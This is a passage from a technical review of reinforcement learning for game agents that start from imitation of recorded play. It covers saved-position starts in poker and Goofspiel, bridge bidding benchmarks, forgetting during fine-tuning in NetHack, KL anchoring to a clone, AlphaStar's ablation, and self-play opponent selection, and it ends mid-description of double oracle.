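*Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) concludes that an agent can learn basic skills by imitating even a flawed expert, and then learn higher-level skills by reinforcement learning. In the bomb example, a flawed expert could be enough because the clone only has to escape the blast often enough for placing bombs to increase its reward.

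Researchers can test positions separately, because records can supply positions without supplying any moves to copy. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues do this with a method they call DAGS. The learner begins with random weights, but some of its self-play games begin in the middle, at a position saved from a recorded game. The starting position comes from the mixture

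$$\tilde d_0^{\beta}=(1-\beta)\,d_0+\beta\,d_{\mathcal D}$$

where $d_0$ is the normal start of the game, $d_{\mathcal D}$ picks uniformly among the saved positions, and $\beta$ is the share of games that begin from a saved position. A saved position contains the complete state, including hidden cards, but each player still sees only what the rules allow.

The researchers needed games that were hard to explore but small enough for exact measurement. They used Kuhn poker, which has three cards and two players, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. They turned every decision in these games into a walk across a grid. To bet, for example, a player has to reach the betting square, which is 10 or 20 steps away, in exactly that many steps. A player who is not on a valid square when time runs out forfeits the game, which is penalised more heavily than any ordinary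 loss. Neither player sees the other walking, so the researchers can convert a trained policy back into probabilities for the original moves and compute its exploitability exactly.

These walks resemble the 15-move example. An untrained network that chooses evenly among five actions (four directions and standing still) reaches a given square 20 steps away with a probability between 1 in $10^{14}$ and 2 in $10^{9}$, depending on how many shortest routes lead there. Training lasted 16 million steps, enough for about 800,000 walks of that length, so a network starting from random play would probably never succeed. For a square 10 steps away, the probability is at most 1 in 39,000, so the network would reach each one at most about 40 times in all of training.

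The learner can start from saved positions along the walk. From one step away, a random move reaches the square one time in five, so the learner soon masters the last step. From two steps away, it then needs only one lucky move, and it can work backwards in this way to the start of the walk.

For each game, the saved positions came from 1,000 games played by a program that always walked perfectly but chose its poker or Goofspiel moves at random, so the records held no strategy worth copying. The results were as follows:

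- Without the walks, every setting reached similarly low exploitability, so the underlying games were easy to explore.
- With 10-step walks, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel stalled at an exploitability of about 4 to 6, while DAGS got substantially lower.
- With 20-step walks, ordinary self-play in Goofspiel stayed at about 6 and learned nothing useful, while DAGS kept improving.
- Kuhn poker showed the same pattern less strongly.

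In Goofspiel, starting every game from a saved position ($\beta=1$) worked better than starting only half of them that way. The researchers think this is because games from the normal start mostly ended in forfeits and gave the learner little to learn from.

This experiment isolates the effect of positions, since the learner took nothing else from the records. It also shows that positions and control skill are hard to separate completely, because good starting positions let the learner learn to walk. The researchers did not include a cloned start, so the experiment does not measure how much of a clone's advantage comes from the positions it visits. They suggest that cloning might also work on grids this simple, and expect DAGS to do better when recorded moves are scarce and the controls are complicated.

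### How saved positions distort beliefs

A saved position reflects the habits of whoever played the recorded game, so in a game with hidden information it can give the learner false beliefs about its current opponent.

Lanier and colleagues built a small game to show this. Player 1 picks A or B, and player 2 then picks A or B without seeing that choice. The table gives player 1's winnings, which player 2 pays:

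| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | −1 | 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 1 | −10 |

At equilibrium both players pick A with probability 11/13, or about 85%. Suppose the recorded players chose at random, and every training game starts from a saved position. Half of those positions are the beginning of the game, a quarter come just after player 1 picked A, and a quarter just after player 1 picked B. Even if the learner playing as player 1 always picks A, a quarter of the games still start after a B. Picking B therefore earns player 2 an average of 1.75, compared with 0.5 for A, so player 2 learns to pick B. Player 1's best reply is to keep picking A, and in the real game player 2 then loses a point every time.

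In the experiment, starting every training game from a saved position left exploitability above 0.7, while ordinary self-play brought it close to zero. Lanier and colleagues prove that starting any fraction of games from saved positions changes this game's equilibrium, as long as the players cannot tell how the game began.

Their remedy is to tell the players how the game began. Each observation includes a flag $f$, which is 0 for a normal start and 1 for a start from a saved position, so the policy becomes $\pi(a\mid o,f)$. Games with $f=0$ are the original game, so an equilibrium of the combined training game contains an equilibrium of the original one. Because a single network handles both cases, the walking skill it learns from saved positions carries over to normal games. The researchers set the flag to 0 for testing.

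When half the games started from saved positions and the flag was in place, the learner coped with 20-step walks and largely avoided the bias. The flag can't help when every game starts from a saved position, because the learner never practises the $f=0$ case. Kuhn poker and Goofspiel showed little sign of the bias at any setting, and the researchers had to design a game to produce it.

Starting from a clone avoids this problem. It changes the network's initial weights but not the game, so the learner's beliefs come from how its opponents actually play.

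Some projects combine a clone with constructed positions. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a Pokémon doubles agent that starts as a clone of public replays and improves through self-play with search. Even from that start, self-play rarely reached lopsided or unusual positions, so the researchers copied live battles partway through, changed details such as a Pokémon's remaining health, and let the search play them out. When they changed a hidden statistic, they drew the new value according to how often players use each value, which should limit how much the change distorts the agent's beliefs.

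### Opponents whose moves carry information

When information is hidden, a cloned opponent is useful because its actions give evidence about what it holds. Suppose a poker opponent has a strong hand half the time. If it bets at random, a bet leaves the chance of a strong hand at 50%. If it is a clone of people who bet with 80% of their strong hands and 20% of their weak ones, a bet raises that chance to 80%. A learner trained against the random opponent therefore does not learn to treat bets as evidence of strength, and may have to relearn the game when its opponents start to play sensibly.

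But a competent opponent is not enough by itself. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026) compares ways of choosing opponents in Big 2, a card game in which players race to get rid of their cards. In all three reported comparisons, an agent that trained only against a good scripted player finished 2.6 to 3.5 percentage points behind one that trained against itself. The paper attributes this to self-play opponents improving with the learner, while the script stays fixed. A clone in self-play also improves, so this result doesn't rule out a benefit from plausible early opponents.

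### Bridge bidding

In bridge, two partnerships hold an auction before they play the cards. Each player holds 13 cards and sees no others during the auction. Players take turns to pass, double the stakes, or name a higher contract (a promise to win a certain number of rounds) than the last. There are 38 possible calls, many of which have coded meanings.

Most researchers train only the bidding and score each contract by computing the result of perfect card play. They measure strength in International Match Points (IMPs) per deal. Each team plays every deal from both sides so that lucky cards cancel out. According to *Joint Policy Search for Multi-agent Collaboration with Imperfect Information* (Tian, Gong and Jiang, 2020), a margin of 0.1 IMPs per deal between programs is significant, and about 1.5 separates a top professional team from an advanced amateur one.

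*A Simple, Solid, and Reproducible Baseline for Bridge Bidding AI* (Kita, Koyamada and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct comparison with a random start. The researchers cloned the bidding of WBridge5 and then improved the clone by self-play with PPO. According to their code repository, sotetsuk's *brl*, the clone lost to WBridge5 by 0.56 IMPs per deal. After PPO it won by 0.88, or by 1.24 when PPO was combined with fictitious play. PPO from random weights lost by 0.64, slightly worse than the clone before self-play.

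The random start scored about 1.5 IMPs worse than the cloned start, even though the published commands give it 5.2 billion steps, twice as many, and a learning rate ten times higher. Both runs used the same PPO program, so the gap is good evidence that the clone caused the improvement in this set-up. However, the learning rates differed, and the repository lists only one score for each method. The comparison also doesn't show which part of the clone's knowledge mattered.

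Other researchers have beaten WBridge5 from a random start. Tian and colleagues trained an agent purely by self-play, then added joint policy search, which tries changes to both partners' bids together because a player who adopts a better code alone only confuses their partner. Their agent beat WBridge5 by 0.63 IMPs per deal over 1,000 deals, with a standard error of 0.22. An earlier agent by the same three researchers, also trained without human data, had won by 0.41 IMPs per deal, but over only 64 deals. A clone is therefore not necessary in bridge, and the failure of one PPO run from random weights may be due as much to that algorithm and its settings as to the game.

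Bridge also has less sparse rewards than the 15-move example, since every deal ends with a score and most expert auctions last between 6 and 15 calls. But a random start doesn't produce sensible auctions. A player who opens with a random legal call chooses among a pass and 35 bids. Twenty of those bids are at the four level or higher, so 56% of the openings are bids to win at least ten of the thirteen rounds. When a player's partner and opponents bid randomly, their bids reveal nothing about anyone's cards. In bridge, a clone probably helps most by providing a partner and opponents whose bids give information about their cards.

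The method in Lockhart, Burch and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Agent Cooperation in Bridge Bidding*, shows where that meaning enters. They cloned WBridge5 from a million deals, and the clone predicted 93.9% of its calls correctly. They then improved the clone through repeated rounds of search. At each decision, the search does the following:

1. It deals the unseen cards at random and usually discards deals in which the current policy would have been unlikely to make the bids so far.
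2. It takes at most four calls that the current policy considers most likely, and plays out the rest of the auction after each one.
3. It raises the probability of the calls that scored best.

The network then learns to copy the search's choices. With a random policy, step 1 would keep every deal with about equal probability, so the bids would provide no evidence about the hidden cards, and step 2 would pick its four calls almost arbitrarily. Lockhart and colleagues say their method does not need the exploration techniques of earlier work because it starts from a fairly strong policy. They did not test a random start, so their results are consistent with that explanation but do not confirm it.

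The same is true of *Competitive Bridge Bidding with Deep Neural Networks* (Rong, Qin and An, 2019). They trained a clone on about a million games from expert human tournaments, then improved it by self-play against earlier versions of the system. The final system beat the clone by 2.29 IMPs per deal over 10,000 deals, which measures the gain from self-play but not the benefit of starting self-play from a clone. *Bridge Bidding via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Belief Monte Carlo Search* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also combined supervised learning, self-play and search.

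| Agent | Starting point | IMPs per deal against WBridge5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rong and colleagues | Clone of human experts | +0.25 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, clone alone | Clone of WBridge5 | −0.11 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, after training | Clone of WBridge5 | +0.57 |
| Lockhart and colleagues, with search during play | Clone of WBridge5 | +0.85 |
| Qiu and colleagues | Supervised learning | +0.98 |
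| Kita and colleagues, best version | Clone of WBridge5 | +1.24 |
| Kita and colleagues, no clone | Random weights | −0.64 |
| Tian and colleagues | Random weights | +0.63 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Rong and colleagues played only 64 deals against WBridge5, while Lockhart and colleagues played 10,000 but used the one of bridge's four scoring tables that gives the smallest margins. Agents from a random start may also gain an unfair edge by inventing bidding codes that WBridge5 cannot interpret, whereas tournament rules require partners to explain their codes to their opponents. Agents that begin as clones of WBridge5 stay closer to its code, so they have less opportunity to gain this edge. Lockhart and colleagues checked whether their own agent was simply exploiting WBridge5's weaknesses by looking at the roughly 20% of deals in which one side never bid. It still won those by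 up to 0.37 IMPs per deal.

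## Passing from imitation to reinforcement learning without losing the skill

In bridge, self-play turned clones that lost to WBridge5 into agents that beat it. But reinforcement learning can also destroy a clone's skill. Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem*, started from a clone that scored over 5,000 points in NetHack, a single-player game set in a randomly generated dungeon. Fine-tuning with a version of PPO reduced its score to 647, below the 776 of an agent trained from random weights. Self-play can't have caused this loss because NetHack has no opponent, so switching from imitation to reinforcement learning is enough to cause it.

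### What goes wrong in the first updates

Plain behaviour cloning does not train a critic, so the clone starts reinforcement learning with one that makes random forecasts. PPO estimates each move's advantage mostly from changes in those forecasts, because the real result carries little weight until late in the game. For a move $n$ steps before the end, that weight is $(\gamma\lambda)^n$. Straka and Schmid used $\lambda=0.95$ without discounting in Generals.io, so the weight is 0.006 for a move 100 steps before the end. Nearly all the rest of the advantage is noise if the critic is untrained. Many PPO programs also rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread, so even tiny random forecasts produce full-sized updates.

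Noisy updates do more harm to a good policy than to a random one. Suppose a clone plays the right move 80% of the time and spreads the other 20% over poor moves. An unlucky batch shifts probability from the right move to the poor ones. PPO's clipping limits only the change in each update, so ten unlucky batches that each cut the right move's probability by a fifth would reduce it to 9%.

Even with accurate advantage estimates, the learner can forget. The same weights determine its moves in every position, so an update that improves play in one position can worsen it in another. Training repairs this damage only if the learner often visits the affected position.

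Wołczyk and colleagues built a toy task small enough to show this by hand. An agent walks right along a corridor to fetch an apple, then walks left to bring it home. It observes $o=-c$ on the way out and $o=c$ on the way back, and it steps right with probability

$$\pi(\text{right}\mid o)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(wo+b)}}$$

The agent has only two weights, $w$ and $b$, and before fine-tuning it has learned only the trip home.

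Suppose $c=0.1$ and the agent wrongly steps right 5% of the time on the way home. The smallest weights that produce this are $w=-0.3$ and $b=-3$. Nearly all the skill is in $b$, which affects both trips, so the agent also steps right only 5% of the time on the way out. If fine-tuning then teaches it to step right 95% of the time on the way out, mainly by raising $b$ to about 2.9, it will also step right 94% of the time on the way home. It can't correct this until it reaches the apple and starts practising the trip home again.

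With $c=1$, the weights for the same skill start at $w=b=-1.5$. Learning the way out moves them to $w=-3$ and $b=0$, which leaves the trip home unchanged. In Wołczyk and colleagues' experiments, forgetting did get worse as $c$ shrank and as the corridor grew longer.

A clone trained on complete games learns every stage, but during fine-tuning it may reach the later stages too rarely to keep its skill there. The NetHack clone learned from 115 billion moves by AutoAscend, a rule-based program that plays far into the dungeon, but its errors compound and it rarely leaves the first level. To measure the skill lost on deeper levels, Wołczyk and colleagues saved 200 games when AutoAscend first entered the fourth level and had the agents continue from there. The plain fine-tuned agent's results on these levels fell soon after fine-tuning began.

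In self-play, forgetting is harder to notice because the opponent forgets too. A learner wins about half its games against its current copy whatever skills both have lost, so researchers need to keep testing it against the original clone and other fixed opponents. After plain self-play in Generals.io, Straka and Schmid's agent won 68.8% of 2,000 games against the clone. But according to *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning*, it always converged to one style, gathering a large army and attacking, and players who defended well could beat it. When both sides play this way, long games with a slow build-up become rare, so the agent gets little practice at them.

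The clone can also be too confident in its usual actions for the agent to learn new ones. If the clone gives a strong alternative a probability of 0.0005, the agent tries it about once in 2,000 visits to that kind of position. One try may not be enough either, because an agent that can't yet use an action well may learn to avoid it, as a random player learns to avoid bombs in Pommerman. Vinyals and colleagues describe a StarCraft II policy that has learned to fight with ground units but uses aircraft badly at first, so training steers it away from them.

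### Preparing the critic

Training the critic on the recorded games, as Straka and Schmid did, takes the least compute, but the critic then predicts results between the recorded players. Suppose those players win 80% of games from some position, but the clone wins only 55% when playing against itself. With +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, the critic predicts 0.6, while the clone's average result is 0.1. Until the critic adjusts, it underrates the clone's moves from that position by about 0.5.

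Fitting the critic to the clone's own games avoids this mismatch. The clone plays with its policy fixed, and only the critic learns. Wołczyk and colleagues did this for 500 million steps of NetHack. They froze the rest of the network because the critic and the policy shared most of their layers, and training the critic through those layers would have changed the policy. This warm-up takes a lot of play that doesn't improve the policy. Theirs took most of a day on one A100 graphics processor.

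A fitted critic doesn't prevent forgetting. Wołczyk and colleagues describe the warm-up as a step in preparing the clone, but the plain fine-tuned agent still ended at 647 points. An accurate critic reduces the noise in the positions the learner visits, but it doesn't protect skills in positions the learner no longer visits.

Researchers can also rely less on the critic by raising $\lambda$ towards 1, but this makes the advantage estimates noisier. Straka and Schmid chose 0.95 because their games lasted hundreds of steps and their hardware limited the batch size.

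### Small learning rates and frozen layers

A small learning rate, such as Kita and colleagues used for their bridge clone, limits how far the early noise can move the policy while the critic improves. It also slows progress, because it shrinks the useful updates as much as the harmful ones, and it doesn't identify which weights to protect. In the corridor task, a tenth of the learning rate would spread the same forgetting over about ten times as many updates.

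Freezing layers stops part of the network from changing at all. For the 2025 Generals.io agent, researchers froze the torso, the large part of the network that turns the board into features, and trained only the policy and critic heads. They did this for speed, because the simulator ran on CPUs at about 3,500 steps per second and updating the whole network "barely helped at this stage and was much slower".

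Freezing also keeps the critic's updates from disturbing the features the policy uses. But a frozen torso provides only the features that helped predict human moves and winners. If a better strategy depends on something else, such as a pattern that strong human players ignore, the heads may not be able to detect it. Freezing the torso also doesn't rule out forgetting, because the policy head still shares its weights across all positions. For example, the agent in the corridor task consists only of a head, and it still forgets the trip home.

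Elastic weight consolidation is a softer version of freezing. It adds the penalty

$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{clone}})^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a weight of the network and $F_i$ estimates how strongly the clone's move probabilities depend on it. Important weights stay close to their old values, and unimportant ones move freely. It needs no recorded games and little extra computing. In NetHack it raised the fine-tuned agent's score from 647 to 3,976, still below the clone's.

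### Keeping the policy from narrowing

An entropy bonus counters overconfidence by rewarding the policy for spreading probability over more moves, but it treats good and bad moves alike. In a game with 500 legal moves, most of the added probability goes to blunders, and one blunder can ruin a long sequence of good moves. A bonus large enough to preserve useful alternatives may therefore undo part of what the clone learned. Wołczyk and colleagues set the bonus to zero whenever they used a method for retaining the clone's skill.

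The entropy bonus can also have less effect than expected. In a later Generals.io run from random weights, the policy's entropy dropped sharply early in training and then declined very slowly, whatever schedule Straka used for the bonus.

Reward shaping is another way to correct a style that has become too narrow. Straka and Schmid gave each position $s$ a potential $\phi(s)$, which was higher when the agent had more land, troops and castles than its opponent. They then changed the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

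$$r_{\text{shaped}}=r+\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$$

Over a whole game, the potentials of the intermediate positions cancel. With no discounting and a potential of zero at the end, the total reward from position $s_0$ onwards is the result of the game minus $\phi(s_0)$. No later move changes $\phi(s_0)$, so the best policy stays the same, but the agent gets feedback sooner about moves that build an advantage.

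The shaped agent won 71.9% of 2,000 games against the agent from plain self-play, and 73.6% against the clone. But shaping requires someone to decide what counts as an advantage, and this choice matters more in practice than you would expect from the theory. Runs with different weights on land, troops and castles produced visibly different styles of play.

### The KL anchor and its formula

A KL anchor penalises the learner directly for moving away from the clone's play. Consider a single position in which move $a$ leads to an average result of $Q(a)$. The learner chooses its probabilities $\pi(a)$ to maximise

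$$J(\pi)=\sum_a \pi(a)Q(a)-\lambda\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}$$

The last sum is $\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{clone}})$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the anchor. (This $\lambda$ has nothing to do with the one in PPO's advantages.) To find the best $\pi$, define

$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_b\pi_{\text{clone}}(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}$$

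where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $Q(a)=\lambda\log\pi^*(a)-\lambda\log\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)+\lambda\log Z$. Substituting this into $J$ cancels the clone's probabilities and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\lambda\log Z-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is largest only when $\pi=\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy:

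$$\pi(a)\propto\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

The new policy starts from the clone's probabilities and scales each one up or down according to that move's value. Suppose the clone plays three moves with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their values are 0, 0.5 and 1, so the clone's least likely move is the best one.

| | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
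| Value $Q$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Anchored policy, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Anchored policy, $\lambda=0.1$ | under 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With $\lambda=0.5$, the multipliers are $e^0=1$, $e^1\approx2.7$ and $e^2\approx7.4$. Multiplying the clone's probabilities by these gives 0.70, 0.54 and 0.74, and dividing by their sum, 1.98, gives the row in the table. With $\lambda=0.1$, the multiplier for the best move is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so the clone's preferences hardly matter.

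Under the formula, the anchor also limits how much a bad critic can distort the cloned policy. If the critic overrates a move by 0.2, its odds against the other moves are multiplied by 1.5 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and by 7.4 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. A strong anchor therefore makes sense early, when the critic is unreliable, and a weaker one later. Wołczyk and colleagues started with a weight of 0.5 and multiplied it by 0.99998 each training step, which halves it about every 35,000 steps. AlphaStar kept its penalty throughout training.

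In practice, researchers don't apply the formula directly, because $Q$ isn't known exactly and changes as the players change. Instead, they add the KL penalty to the loss, and gradient steps move the policy towards the one the formula gives. This requires keeping a copy of the clone and running it on every training position, which takes extra memory and time.

The direction of the KL divergence matters as well. Wołczyk and colleagues penalised $\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{clone}}\,\|\,\pi)$, with the two policies swapped, which leads to a different answer:

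$$\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)}{\mu-Q(a)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the number, larger than every $Q(a)$, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the same three moves and $\lambda=0.1$, the policy is 0.07, 0.04 and 0.89. The clone's favourite move keeps a probability of 7%, compared with 0.03% under the exponential formula. This direction heavily penalises abandoning a move that the clone often plays, so the policy keeps more of the clone's variety.

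### How the anchor biases the result

An anchor that never fades permanently biases the policy towards the clone. Suppose the clone plays one move 70% of the time and an excellent alternative once in 1,000 times. Results range from −1 to 1, so the values of the two moves can differ by at most 2. With $\lambda=0.5$, the alternative ends up only 8% as likely as the common move, even if the alternative always wins and the common move always loses. With $\lambda=0.1$, the alternative becomes the more likely of the two once its value is 0.66 higher. Under the exponential formula, a move to which the clone gives zero probability stays at zero, whatever its value.

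In a hidden-information game, the bias can also leave the policy exploitable. Take the rock-paper-scissors clone that plays rock half the time, and suppose two copies train against each other, each with an anchor to that clone. At the point where neither gains by changing, after paying the penalty, the policies are as follows:

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
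| Anchored, $\lambda=0.5$ | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Anchored, $\lambda=0.1$ | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium without an anchor | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |

The anchored players still favour the clone's habits, but even the strongly anchored one is harder to exploit than the clone. The naive learner jumps to always playing paper, whereas the anchored players make a smaller, predictable error that shrinks as $\lambda$ does.

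The bias is worse when the clone is weak. Han and colleagues copied AlphaStar's fixed penalty in TStarBot-X, but their clone was weaker than AlphaStar's, which they attributed to a smaller network and games from only one faction. They concluded that holding the main agent near this clone kept it from improving efficiently. Wołczyk and colleagues also warn that methods for retaining a poor policy can stop the learner from improving.

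### Anchoring to something other than the clone

The same formula works for any reference policy, including those that use no human data. If the reference is uniform random play, the clone's probabilities drop out and the policy becomes $\pi(a)\propto e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$, as it does with an entropy bonus. According to *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, self-play with a strong pull towards uniform play converges to a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better moves more often but still sometimes choose worse ones.

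A uniform reference does not bias play toward human habits, which suits games like rock-paper-scissors, but it does not help the policy find good moves among hundreds. Suppose one of 500 moves is worth 0.5 and the rest are worth 0. With $\lambda=0.1$, a policy anchored to uniform play chooses the good move 23% of the time. If the reference is a clone that already plays it 40% of the time, the anchored policy chooses it 99% of the time.

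The reference can also move. Suppose each round of training uses the policy from the previous round as its reference, and the values stay the same. After $k$ rounds, the policy is

$$\pi_k(a)\propto\pi_{\text{clone}}(a)\,e^{kQ(a)/\lambda}$$

Five rounds with $\lambda=0.5$ give the same policy as one round with $\lambda=0.1$. A penalty of this kind slows each step but doesn't keep the learner near the clone in the long run. Straka argues that PPO's clipping already has the same effect.

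Han and colleagues added a moving reference to TStarBot-X. They kept the fixed penalty for moving away from the clone, and in the last 15 days of a 57-day run they also penalised the agent for moving away from its own saved copy from about 12 hours earlier. The new penalty applied only to the first four minutes of each game, after which the agent was free to explore. The agent's rating rose noticeably faster once they added this penalty. The main run alone can't prove that the penalty was the cause, because they added it partway through. But in separate seven-day runs with the same amount of computing, the version with the penalty also beat the one without it.

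A running average of the learner's own weights is a smoother choice. In *EMAgnet* (2026), the reference has its own weights $\theta_{\text{mag}}$, and after each round of learning they move a small way towards the learner's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\text{mag}}\leftarrow(1-\tau)\,\theta_{\text{mag}}+\tau\,\theta$$

The averaged policy lags behind the learner, so using it as the reference resists the sudden swings that drive cycles in self-play, without pulling the learner towards random moves forever. *Data-Augmented Game Starts* reports that this reference led to lower exploitability than a uniform one in several test games. The averaged policy can also play better than the learner. *EMAgnet* reports significantly lower exploitability for the averaged policy than for the latest one in four games, including a biased version of rock-paper-scissors and a version of Goofspiel with control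 tasks, though this didn't hold in every game.

If training starts from a clone, the running average of the learner's weights also starts there, but the clone's share shrinks quickly. With $\tau=0.01$, the clone's weights make up 37% of the average after 100 updates and less than 1% after 500. A running average can therefore make the transition to reinforcement learning more gradual, but it can't preserve a skill that the learner doesn't use for thousands of updates.

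### Which positions the anchor covers

A KL penalty protects the clone's skill only in the positions where researchers apply it. Wołczyk and colleagues compared two choices in NetHack. One, which they call kickstarting, applied the penalty to positions from the learner's own games. The other applied it to positions from about 8,000 recorded games by AutoAscend, which go much deeper into the dungeon. The table gives average scores over 1,000 games from the last saved version of each run:

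| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Random start | 776 |
| Clone, plain fine-tuning | 647 |
| Clone, elastic weight consolidation | 3,976 |
| Clone, KL penalty on recorded positions | 7,610 |
| Clone, KL penalty on the learner's own positions | 10,588 |

Both KL penalties took the agent past the clone's score of just over 5,000, and kickstarting roughly doubled it, to 10,588. Plain fine-tuning scored 647. That comparison is imperfect because the runs with a penalty had no entropy bonus, but a small entropy bonus is unlikely to explain a gap that large. The two penalties also had different settings, since the one on recorded positions had a weight of 2 and never decayed.

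Kickstarting scored higher overall, but the agent largely lost a skill that it rarely practised. NetHack has a branch of levels based on the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Solving them brings no immediate points but unlocks equipment that matters later. The learner's early games never reached these levels, so the kickstarting penalty didn't apply there. By contrast, the penalty on recorded positions trained the skill throughout.

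The choice matters even more when the starting policy knows only the later part of a task. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, Wołczyk and colleagues trained a policy on the seventh room onwards and then fine-tuned it on the whole game. A penalty for departing from the old policy in positions from the later rooms preserved its skill there while it learned the earlier ones. Kickstarting failed because it also made the agent copy the old policy in the early rooms, where that policy had learned nothing. In a sequence of four robot tasks, where the starting policy knew only the last two, the agent trained with the penalty completed all four 80% of the time, while plain fine-tuning did no better than starting from a random policy.

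Han and colleagues anchored the agent only in a few critical positions, using hand-written rules instead of the clone. One rule was to build anti-air technology after seeing an enemy air unit, and another was to upgrade the main base after seeing the opponent do so. A game may contain thousands of steps and only one such decision, so reinforcement learning is slow to discover the right move. The anchor made the agent choose these moves more often, and it played slightly better. This method needs an expert to write the rules, but a few may be enough to cover rare decisions that an ordinary anchor would barely affect.

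These results come mostly from games without an opponent. In self-play, a change in the opponent's style can also make old positions rare, so the same argument should apply. The NetHack experiments don't test this directly.

### AlphaStar's human-data ablation

AlphaStar provides the most direct evidence for starting from a clone and anchoring to it in a large hidden-information game. In its full training system, every agent started from the clone, and a KL penalty pulled it towards the clone throughout reinforcement learning. The main agents also received extra rewards for following $z$, a summary of a human player's strategy.

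To calculate these rewards, Vinyals and colleagues drew a $z$ from the human games and compared it with what the agent built. One reward depended on how many changes were needed to turn the agent's build order into the human one. Others counted the differences in which units, buildings, effects and upgrades appeared during the game. Each reward was active only 25% of the time, so the agent could still depart from the human plan when winning required it. The rewards gave the agent a reason to practise strategies such as building aircraft while it still used them badly.

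Vinyals and colleagues then ran an ablation, removing parts of the system to see how much each contributes. They used a simpler set-up than the full system, with one map and both players using the Protoss faction. Each agent trained for at most 10 billion steps, half against its current copy and half against past versions. The full run lasted 44 days, and at the reported speed each of its agents would have processed about 190 billion steps.

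They rated each agent from 11,000 games against a fixed group of test agents. Each row below adds one use of human data to the row above, except the second, which is the clone without reinforcement learning:

| Agent | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no human data | 149 |
| Clone alone | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning from the clone | 1,020 |
| With the KL penalty added | 1,400 |
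| With the statistic $z$ added | 1,540 |

On the same scale, a bot that never acts is rated 0, the game's very easy built-in bot 418, and its elite bot 603. The agent with no human data was therefore weaker than the very easy bot after 10 billion steps.

The paper's rating formula gives the chance of winning as $1/(1+e^{-d/400})$, where $d$ is the difference in ratings. Chess ratings use 10 instead of $e$, so the same difference implies a smaller advantage here than in chess. By this formula, an agent trained by reinforcement learning from the clone's weights alone would beat the clone only 55% of the time. An agent trained with the KL penalty added would beat the first agent 72% of the time, and the agent with $z$ would beat the agent with only the penalty 59% of the time.

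Starting from the clone's weights made the largest difference, adding 871 points over training with no human data, but the clone already had nearly all of that skill. When Vinyals and colleagues added the KL penalty, the gain over the clone rose from 84 points to 464. This fits the view that plain fine-tuning loses part of the clone's skill as fast as it finds new skill. The ratings can't confirm it, because a failure to explore, or a narrowing of style in self-play, would produce the same numbers.

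The ablation also doesn't isolate every part. It has no agent that starts from random weights with a KL penalty towards the clone, so it doesn't show whether the starting weights still matter once the penalty is in place. It also has no agent that uses $z$ without the penalty. The test opponents may have favoured human data as well. They included 17 agents trained to follow chosen strategies and 40 early agents from the full AlphaStar run, and both groups' training relied on human play.

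The training budget also limits what can be concluded from the results. The ablation gave each agent 10 billion steps, about a twentieth of one agent's full training, which may be too few for a randomly initialised agent to learn to play at all. It shows only how well each agent played at the end of those steps.

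## Choosing the opponents during fine-tuning

During self-play fine-tuning, a clone's opponents determine which positions it visits and which of its mistakes lose games. A learner that plays only its current copy can cycle through strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, while one that plays mostly old copies may spend its time on opponents it already beats. In AlphaStar's human-data ablation, the agents played half their games against their current copy and half against their own past versions.

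The clearest comparison of rules for choosing opponents comes from Pokémon doubles, where Angliss and colleagues trained the same network under three such rules, starting both from a clone and from random weights. The starting point mattered more than the choice of rule.

### Current policy, fictitious play and double oracle

The simplest rule is to let the current policy play both sides. After each batch of games, PPO updates the weights, and the new policy plays both sides of the next batch. The learner can train on both players' moves, since it made all of them.

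Fictitious play keeps a pool of past policies. Angliss and colleagues used this version:

1. Save a frozen copy of the learner from time to time and add it to the pool.
2. Draw an opponent from the pool, with every copy equally likely.
3. Play a batch of games against it, update the learner, and draw again.
4. When the budget runs out, keep the latest learner.

In the stricter textbook version, as Rudolph and colleagues describe it, each round computes a full best response to the average of all earlier policies, and the exploitability of that average approaches zero as the rounds continue. The guarantee applies only to the average. In rock-paper-scissors, each best response is normally a single fixed move, which is maximally exploitable, but the average of all the responses slowly approaches playing each move one third of the time. To play the average, a program picks one saved policy at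 random before each game and uses it throughout. Angliss and colleagues keep the last policy instead, so the guarantee doesn't apply to their version.

Double oracle also keeps a pool, but it weights the opponents:

1. Play every pair of policies in the pool against each other and record the win rates.
2. Treat the table of win rates as a small game, in which a move means choosing a policy from the pool, and find its equilibrium by linear programming.
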